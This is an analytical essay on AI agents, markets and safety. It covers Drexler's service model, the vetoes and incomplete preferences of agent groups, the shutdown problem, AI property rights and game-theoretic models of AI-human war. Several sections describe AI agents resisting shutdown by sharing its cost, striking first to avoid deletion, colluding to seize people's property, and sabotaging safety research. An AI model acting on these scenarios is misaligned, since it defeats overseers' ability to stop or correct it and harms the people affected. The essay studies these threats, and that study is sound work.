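Some tasks are hard to divide among specialised agents. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and essays and which kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how a service that understands ideas could pass such an impression to another that writes essays. A capable system may well have specialised parts, but training usually finds better ways to divide the work than people can specify, and people may not understand the result. If many tasks need the same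 abilities, it may also be cheaper to build one system that has them all.

The experiments described earlier give each side some support. Single agents did better at step-by-step planning, but a chain of specialists outperformed a single agent using the same model when the information was in separate archives.

AI development since 2019 has also favoured general systems more than Drexler expected. Developers now train a foundation model, a general model they can adapt to many tasks. Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, illustrates the economics with invented figures. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs the same either way, but automating 100 tasks costs about $1.1 trillion with the general model instead of $100 trillion. Specialised versions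 are still worth making, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

If most services descend from a few foundation models, they may inherit the same flaws. Barnett thinks this risk is roughly offset because a handful of developers are easier to control than thousands. For Drexler's proposal, though, shared flaws seem to matter more than ease of control, because a service that checks plans is much less useful if it has the same blind spots as the service that made them.

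Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, replies that generality is becoming a specialised role, in which a large general model can coordinate the work while small models do most of it. The computing needed to train a model rises roughly with the square of its size, because a larger model also needs more data. The computing that trains one model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each. Specialised models also need expert knowledge and suitable data, but AI systems can increasingly help with both.

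This reply makes the coordinator very important, and Ngo had already argued that such a service could be dangerous. To manage a long project, it would need broad knowledge, skill at planning and a long time horizon. If it also had its own goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Drexler acknowledges in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that a coordinator with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources. He suggests filtering what the coordinator knows, limiting its access to specialists and monitoring how the parts work together.

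A market could in principle do without a coordinator, because prices can determine who does what. That would be a safety advantage over Drexler's design, but current experiments only partly support the idea that a coordinator is unnecessary. Gemp and colleagues' most successful chains relied on a central assessor for much of the planning.

Ngo also expects customers to want more autonomy than bounded services provide. If one AI system gives strategic advice and another carries it out, and a chief executive can't improve on either, the company gains nothing by keeping the executive. It may end up with a combined system whose goal is to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it a more relevant threat than most others.

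Drexler argues, however, that companies have little reason to give up control of strategy. Strategic decisions have high stakes and are rarely urgent, so people have time to evaluate an AI system's advice. The argument is plausible for a merger but much less so for trading, where a company that waits for human approval may lose the deal. Competition would therefore push companies hardest to give up human control in the markets themselves.

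Despite these objections, Ngo thinks a system of services is significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent with unbounded goals. He mainly doubts that services would stay ahead. He expects a unified agent to overtake the services once somebody can build one, and he doesn't trust governments to coordinate well enough to stop anyone from building it.

### A group that cannot rank its options

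Agents that remain separate might still behave as one agent when they trade. In decision theory, a rational agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome and chooses whatever gives the highest utility on average. Drexler argues that a group of such agents need not do this collectively, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth worked out why.

Suppose two agents must choose together, and each can veto any change. The table shows their utilities.

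| Option | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 1 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.5 | 3 |

The second agent vetoes X and the first vetoes Y, so nothing changes. If the group had started at X, it would have stayed there, because the first agent would veto a move to what is now the status quo.

This is different from indifference between X and the status quo. An indifferent group would switch to X after any small improvement. But if an improved version of X gives the agents 3.1 and 0.6, both prefer it to X, and the second agent still vetoes a move to it from the status quo. No single list of utilities can describe this group, because the status quo would have to be worth the same as both X and the improved version, even though the improved version is worth more than X. Such preferences are called incomplete.

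Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, points out that nobody can exploit a group in which every member has a veto. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the original option and less money. Vetoes prevent this because members can block any swap that would leave them worse off. Wentworth also argues that if an agent has a finite set of options and its preferences don't go in circles, some committee with vetoes would behave the same way.

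Markets are Wentworth's main example. Suppose someone offers a market a large amount of computing time in exchange for data. The market accepts if most of the data belongs to an agent that could use all that computing time, but refuses if most of it belongs to an agent that would soon run out of uses for the computing time, even if prices are the same in both cases. The market's preferences therefore depend on who owns what. Wentworth concluded that a market can leave outsiders no easy profits and still have no utility function of its own.

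### Trading away the vetoes

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that capable agents would not leave such gains unclaimed, because agents that can both gain from a deal will look for a way to make it. A market can have consistent preferences about who gets which goods, even though it may look inconsistent to someone who counts only the total goods.

In the example, the two agents could toss a fair coin to choose between X and Y. Each would then get ½ × 3 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.75 on average. This is more than 1, so both would accept. If the numbers were dollars, they could also choose X and have the first agent pay the second $1.25, which would leave each with $1.75 for certain.

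Once the agents pursue such gains, the group acts as if it maximised a sum of their utilities. The sum is 2 for the status quo and 3.5 for X, Y or the coin toss. Suppose a new option, Z, gives each agent 1.6. Agents who could not toss coins would leave the status quo for Z, but agents who can toss coins reject it, because its sum is only 3.2 and both do better with the coin toss.

A diagram shows why this works in general. Plot every result the group can reach, with the first agent's average utility on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. Lotteries can mix any two results, so the region of possible results has no dents. When no change would benefit both agents, the group is on the upper right edge of this region. A straight line can touch the edge at that point with the entire region on or below it. Every point on the line has the same value of

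*w*₁ × (first agent's utility) + *w*₂ × (second agent's utility)

and the line's slope determines the ratio of the weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. The group's choice therefore has the highest weighted sum of all possible results. In the example, moving along the line from Y to X gives the first agent 2.5 and costs the second 2.5, so the weights are equal. The agents don't have to calculate the weights or even know about them.

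When agents can pay one another and value an extra dollar the same at every level of wealth, each dollar has the same weight, so the weighted sum is the traders' surplus. In this sense, a market that is 100% efficient acts like a single agent that maximises surplus.

Soares persuaded Wentworth, who worked with David Lorell to extend the argument to a series of offers in *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023). In their example, John and David share a pizza. John's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy, while David's are 2, 1 and 3.

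Suppose that half the time John and David have mushroom and can swap it only for anchovy, which John vetoes. The other half, they have anchovy and can swap it only for pepperoni, which David vetoes. If both promise not to use these vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, instead of mushroom and anchovy. John's average rises from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5.

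If the second situation came up three times as often as the first, David would lose by always giving way. The contract could then require him to give way with a probability of one third. They would have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom, which they both like less. If a random draw settles in advance which vetoes each gives up, the group can end up with a complete ranking.

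Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever one option is better than another and a third can't be ranked against either, as in the example of X and its improved version, and that only a group that already acts like a single maximiser has nothing to gain from one. Their argument is intuitive, and they leave a rigorous version to others.

### What the argument requires

The agents must be able to enforce their contracts. If the coin lands on X, the second agent gets 0.5 and would rather return to the status quo. If it can back out, the first agent has no reason to accept the risk of getting Y. AI agents might solve this problem by handing the decision to a program that both can inspect, but an agent's promise is unreliable if its owner can later change its instructions.

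Each agent must also lose less from bargaining than the 0.75 it gains from the coin toss, and the two must agree on the odds. If X has probability *p*, the first agent gets 0.5 + 2.5*p* and the second gets 3 − 2.5*p*, so both gain from any *p* between 0.2 and 0.8. Each wants odds that favour it and can exaggerate its dislike of the other option, which is again the problem behind the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Wentworth and Lorell recognise that a breakdown in bargaining could leave a group's preferences incomplete. They add that agents with different beliefs about future offers may not find a contract that suits them both, though the agents could bet instead.

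Finally, the weights must be stable. Suppose the first agent becomes richer and its weight doubles. X is then worth 6.5, Y 4 and the status quo 3, so the group always chooses X. The market before and after the change would look like two optimisers with different aims. Agents could keep the weights stable by insuring one another against changes in wealth. Wentworth and Lorell's alternative title is "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences", and in economics a complete market is one where people can buy a contract for every possible event. Real markets fall well short of this, and newcomers have not signed the existing contracts.

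### Efficiency makes a market more like one agent

A market that captures more of the gains from trade may act more like a single optimiser, and anything that keeps the agents divided also tends to waste value. In the example, vetoes keep the two agents from becoming a unified group, but each gets 1 instead of 1.75. An operator could keep agents divided by banning side payments and long-term contracts, but this would prevent many useful deals.

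Internal markets are probably the most likely to become unified, because their operator can enforce contracts, share information and run copies of one model, all of which make bargaining easier. Markets between agents with different owners have more secrets and weaker enforcement, so they should remain more divided and less efficient.

Whether a group of agents that acts as one is dangerous depends on what it maximises. If it maximises an equally weighted sum of 100 agents' aims, and one agent has strange aims, those aims make up only 1% of the sum. This is an advantage over a single agent, whose strange aims would determine everything it does. The advantage disappears if all 100 agents come from the same foundation model and share the strange aims.

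People outside the market have no weight in what the agents choose. Suppose X and Y each make an outsider worse off by 2. Including the outsider's loss, either option is worth 1.5 in total, less than the 2 of the status quo. The agents still toss a coin between X and Y, although their vetoes would have protected the outsider. That protection would have been accidental, since the same vetoes would also block an option that helped the outsider.

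### What this means for shutdown

Incomplete preferences might also keep an agent from resisting shutdown. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proposes training agents to have them. Such an agent would prefer doing its work well to doing it badly, but would not rank early shutdown against late shutdown. It would then have no reason to spend resources on preventing or causing shutdown.

An agent like this resembles a committee in which one member wants an early shutdown, another wants a late one, and each can veto the other's plans. Wentworth and Lorell consider their result bad news for the proposal. The two members could agree to block shutdown in some situations and cause it in others, and the agent would then interfere with its off switch.

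Thornley replied that an agent can avoid waste without completing its preferences. If it looks ahead, it can see that swapping mushroom for anchovy will let it swap anchovy for pepperoni, and make both trades without ranking mushroom against anchovy. If it doesn't look ahead, it won't notice what it is missing, so it has no reason to change. This is a good reply when an agent would have to change its own preferences, but it is weaker when something else selects the agents, as Wentworth and Lorell note a designer or a training process might. A market that rewards wealth could have the same effect, because groups that capture more gains would grow faster.

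A simpler problem for a market is that divided agents may still all oppose shutdown. Suppose shutdown gives both agents in the example a utility of 0. The group cannot rank X against the status quo, but even without a contract it ranks both outcomes above shutdown. Agents that earn money by trading would usually all prefer the market to stay open, so keeping them divided on other matters offers little protection.

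A more efficient group of agents also has more to lose from a shutdown, and its members can share the burden of preventing one. Suppose two agents could block a shutdown by giving up a total of 1.5 units of utility. At the status quo, each has a utility of 1, so neither would give up 1.5 alone to keep it. With an enforceable contract, they could give up 0.75 each.

An efficient market need not resist shutdown. If the agents perform bounded tasks and gain nothing from continuing afterwards, the group loses nothing when somebody stops it between tasks. If the principals want a market that people can stop, and the agents represent them faithfully, that wish is part of what the group maximises.

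A market that acts like a single agent can still lack a single off switch, because its agents may run on different companies' computers and hold money in different accounts. A badly aligned market could therefore be as persistent as one powerful agent while running on hardware scattered across a network.

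## Whether gains from trade would keep powerful agents from using force

Even if people cannot switch off a badly aligned agent, it will not necessarily attack them. An AI that wants only paperclips could work for wages and spend them on paperclips. It would do its employer's work without sharing the employer's values, as many human employees do. If this also holds for very capable agents, people can be safe even if the agents' goals don't exactly match their own.

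### The case for letting AI agents own property

Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the most detailed version of this argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider AI systems with roughly human abilities that plan strategically and have somewhat different goals from people. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property, and the developer will want to retrain or delete it once a better aligned replacement is available. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first, and so do people who expect the AI to attack. The table shows the payoffs in their model.

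| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to delete it.

A right not to be deleted might not help either. People could still make the AI work for them, and it would tolerate this only if it got more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. People would make it work only if they got more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is only 3,999.

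Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights companies have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts can enforce small contracts, such as an agreement to trade a vaccine for computing time, and each leaves both sides better off. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, since there might be no court left to enforce it after a breach. An AI with property would have something to lose, so fines could deter it. Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to privacy, self-copying and self-improvement, because these could suddenly shift the balance of power.

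In a post with the same title as the paper, Barnett (2024) writes that it matches many of his thoughts, though his version relies more on society as a whole. He argues that a very skilled AI could earn very high wages, so it would have little reason to risk a coup. People might live on their investments and on welfare payments. AI agents would also have a selfish reason to respect the property of people who could no longer defend it, because newer models will make today's agents obsolete too.

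### What an agent can expect from fighting

Whether an agent prefers peace depends on what it could gain by force. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of bargaining between states. Suppose an AI and humanity have 100 units of resources to divide. If they fight, the AI wins with probability 0.9, the fighting destroys 20 units, and the winner takes the rest. The AI then expects 0.9 × 80 = 72 units and people expect 8. The AI will accept peace only if it gets more than 72, so people can keep less than 28.

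| AI's chance of winning | Units destroyed | Least the AI would accept | Most that people could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 90% | 20 | 72 | 28 |
| 99% | 20 | 79.2 | 20.8 |
| 99% | 5 | 94.05 | 5.95 |
| 99% | 1 | 98.01 | 1.99 |

Some division of resources is always better for both sides than war, because peace saves whatever the war would destroy. But people's share shrinks towards nothing as the AI becomes more confident of winning and the damage falls. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to ignore the damage, partly because people facing defeat could destroy what they were about to lose. Only damage to things the AI values would deter it, though, and a pandemic that killed people but left power stations intact might do very little of that damage.

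Trade improves these terms if it creates value that would be lost in a war. If peaceful trade adds 30 units, there are 130 to divide. The AI still demands 72, so people can keep up to 58. But if the AI could produce the extra 30 units by itself after winning, it expects 0.9 × 110 = 99 from fighting, and people can keep at most 31. Trade therefore protects people mainly to the extent that the AI needs them alive and free to produce the gains from trade.

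The AI's attitude to risk also matters. If resources are worth their square root to the AI, so that four times as much is only twice as good, it would accept a guaranteed 64.8 units instead of fighting. But an AI whose project needs at least 75 units would turn down a guaranteed 74, since fighting gives it a 90% chance of having enough.

Other agents could make seizure less attractive by punishing it. If a victorious AI had a 50% chance of losing 40 units to them, its expected gain from fighting would fall from 72 to 54.

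### Repeated trade

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker but ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than it could have gained by attacking. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation values a gain in the distant future as much as one today. They write that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of trades required.

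Future trade doesn't always outweigh the gain from an attack. With a discount factor of δ per trade, as in the price-fixing example, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.999, that is only 3,000, so an attack worth 5,000 is better than any number of trades. Trade is worth more only if δ is above 0.9994. An agent that trades once a day could discount the future by nearly 20% a year and still prefer to trade, but one that trades once a year would have to discount it by less than 0.06% a year. An agent that expects its developer to replace it within months also has little future trade to lose, unless it cares about what its successors will gain.

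Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side has to trust the other not to strike first. If trading is worth 6,000 in total, it is the better choice as long as the other side's chance of attacking is below one half, but if it is worth 5,100, a 10% chance of attack is enough to make striking first better. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium and suggest that granting rights would help signal peaceful intentions.

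### Why a peaceful bargain might fail

If peace always leaves more to share than war does, wars between rational parties need an explanation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises two reasons that the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995. One is that the parties have private information that they may misrepresent, and the other is that they cannot commit to keeping an agreement.

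In the example, the AI demands 72 units because it thinks it has a 90% chance of winning. If people think the odds are even, they demand at least 40, and the two demands add up to 112. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has experienced a war between people and AI. Both sides might also bluff.

Commitment is difficult if the AI is growing stronger. Suppose its chance of winning a war is 30% today and will be 90% next year. People would expect 56 units from attacking now, but could keep at most 28 by waiting. The AI could promise to accept a smaller share next year, but by then it would have an incentive to break the promise. The AI may also foresee that people will attack early, and strike first. Goldstein therefore recommends capping increases in AI capabilities and measuring them better, and concludes that war is a serious risk even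 if both sides act rationally.

### What comparative advantage leaves out

Comparative advantage seems to offer some reassurance, since people could usefully specialise in something even if AI were better at everything. The best-known objection is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It responds to the claim that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of other resources. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

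People might offer to work in exchange for the sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that this is like hoping to sell Arnault a cookie for $77. Arnault would enjoy the cookie, but he can buy one for less elsewhere. The theory of comparative advantage also assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay.

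A simple case shows both problems. Suppose a person's work saves an AI $5 a day in computing, while the land and energy that keep the person alive could earn the AI $20 a day. The AI gains by hiring the person at any wage below $5 a day, as the theory predicts, but the person cannot live on that. A person who owned the land could rent it out for $20 a day and live on the rent. But the AI would gain more by taking the land than by hiring the owner or paying rent, so the person's survival depends on the AI respecting property rights.

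*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains why the theory of comparative advantage cannot protect weaker agents from force. The theory compares trading with being left alone, so it assumes that each side owns itself and can refuse to trade. Horses could not refuse. European settlers could have gained by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but some could gain more by taking their land. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the related point that the market wage for human labour doesn't have to cover what people need. About 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, although comparative advantage applies to them too.

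In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) replies that people differ from horses in three ways. Engines could replace horses completely, but AI is a less perfect substitute for people. People can use new technology and capital to become more productive. They also own the AI systems, and will spend some of the proceeds on things other people make. The first two differences are good reasons to expect wages to hold up for longer than horses' work did. The third depends on people keeping their property, which is the point in dispute.

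Salib and Goldstein's reply depends on which resource is scarce. An AI short of chips but with plenty of energy might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy would do better to maintain the servers itself and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein suggest that more powerful AI might overcome energy shortages, for example by developing fusion. This would help only if the AI's demand for energy grew more slowly than its supply. Yudkowsky's AI could find a use for all the Sun's light, so its demand would always exceed its supply.

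Hiring people could also leave an AI worse off if it has to supervise slow and unreliable workers, however valuable its own time is. A commenter on the post about horses compares hiring people to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients.

### Deals with early misaligned AI systems

A more limited proposal is to make deals with misaligned AI systems before any of them is strong enough to take over. An early system can't be confident that later ones will share its aims, so, like humans, it may want to stop them from taking control. For example, its developer could offer it money or computing power in return for evidence that it has sabotaged safety research. Unlike the payments for honest reports described earlier, such a deal would require the AI to reveal that its aims are bad.

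Four factors largely determine whether a deal is possible:

| Factor | What could reduce it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Value to people | The AI is too weak to offer much, or people already control it well | Buying evidence or work that they can't get otherwise |
| Value to the AI | The developer has no authority to offer what the AI wants | Involving governments, or asking the AI what it wants |
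| The AI's trust in people | The offer may be a test, or people may take the payment back | Paying immediately and irreversibly |
| People's trust in the AI | The AI may lie or behave differently in another conversation | Buying things that people can check at once |

The factors multiply because each one scales down what remains after the others. Let *V* be the value to people of what the AI promises and *a* the chance that it delivers. People would then pay at most *aV*. Let *h* be the chance, in the AI's view, that people will pay, and *u* the value to the AI of each dollar it receives, compared with a dollar it could spend freely. If accepting the deal costs the AI *R*, a deal is possible only if

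*V* × *a* × *h* × *u* > *R*

Suppose the evidence is worth $10 million to people and revealing it costs the AI the equivalent of $1 million. If *a*, *h* and *u* are all one half, the left side is $1.25 million, which exceeds the AI's cost, so a deal is possible. If the AI's trust in people falls to 30%, the left side drops to $750,000 and the deal fails. A larger offer can make up for some distrust, but no offer is large enough if any factor is zero.

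The AI's trust may be the hardest to gain, because developers can give it false memories or fake a negotiation. Even if the AI receives real money, it has no legal right to keep it, a problem Salib and Goldstein's proposal would address. Considering an offer could also reveal that the AI is misaligned. A developer could reduce this risk by telling every system to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that interest in an offer wouldn't be evidence of misalignment.

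Timing may be just as difficult. People have little reason to pay an AI while they can fully control it, and they may be unable to offer it enough once it can take over. If capabilities grow quickly, there may be very little time between these two stages. Paying an AI for evidence seems more likely to work than paying it for a promise not to take over, because people can check the evidence before the AI becomes much stronger.

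### When agents trade at people's expense

Punishment by other agents protects people only if those agents consider people's property worth defending. Suppose ten AI agents own 7 units each and people own 30. An agent that seized people's property while acting alone would risk punishment by the other nine. But if all ten act together and the seizure destroys 10 units, each agent gains 2 of the remaining 20, and they can still trade with one another. They would hold back only if trade with people were worth more than 2 units to each of them, which becomes less likely as agents trade more among themselves.

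Barnett's point about obsolescence is a partial answer, because agents that take people's property set a precedent that newer agents could use against them. But the agents could agree to protect every AI agent's property but not people's. People and AI systems are easy to tell apart, and people might make the same distinction when deciding whose property to respect.

Goldstein describes how agents might develop the necessary cooperation. They could begin with strikes, then pool money for research, form protection schemes against hostile people and rogue agents, and eventually raise taxes. Each step could benefit the agents taking part, and the early ones need not involve violence. Salib and Goldstein worry particularly about copies of one system, which might coordinate so easily that rights to trade would no longer give them a reason to keep the peace.

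Agents could also harm people through lawful trade alone. If they bid up the price of land and energy, people who live on wages could be unable to afford food. People who own land or shares in AI companies would gain from the same rise in prices, as long as the agents respected their ownership.
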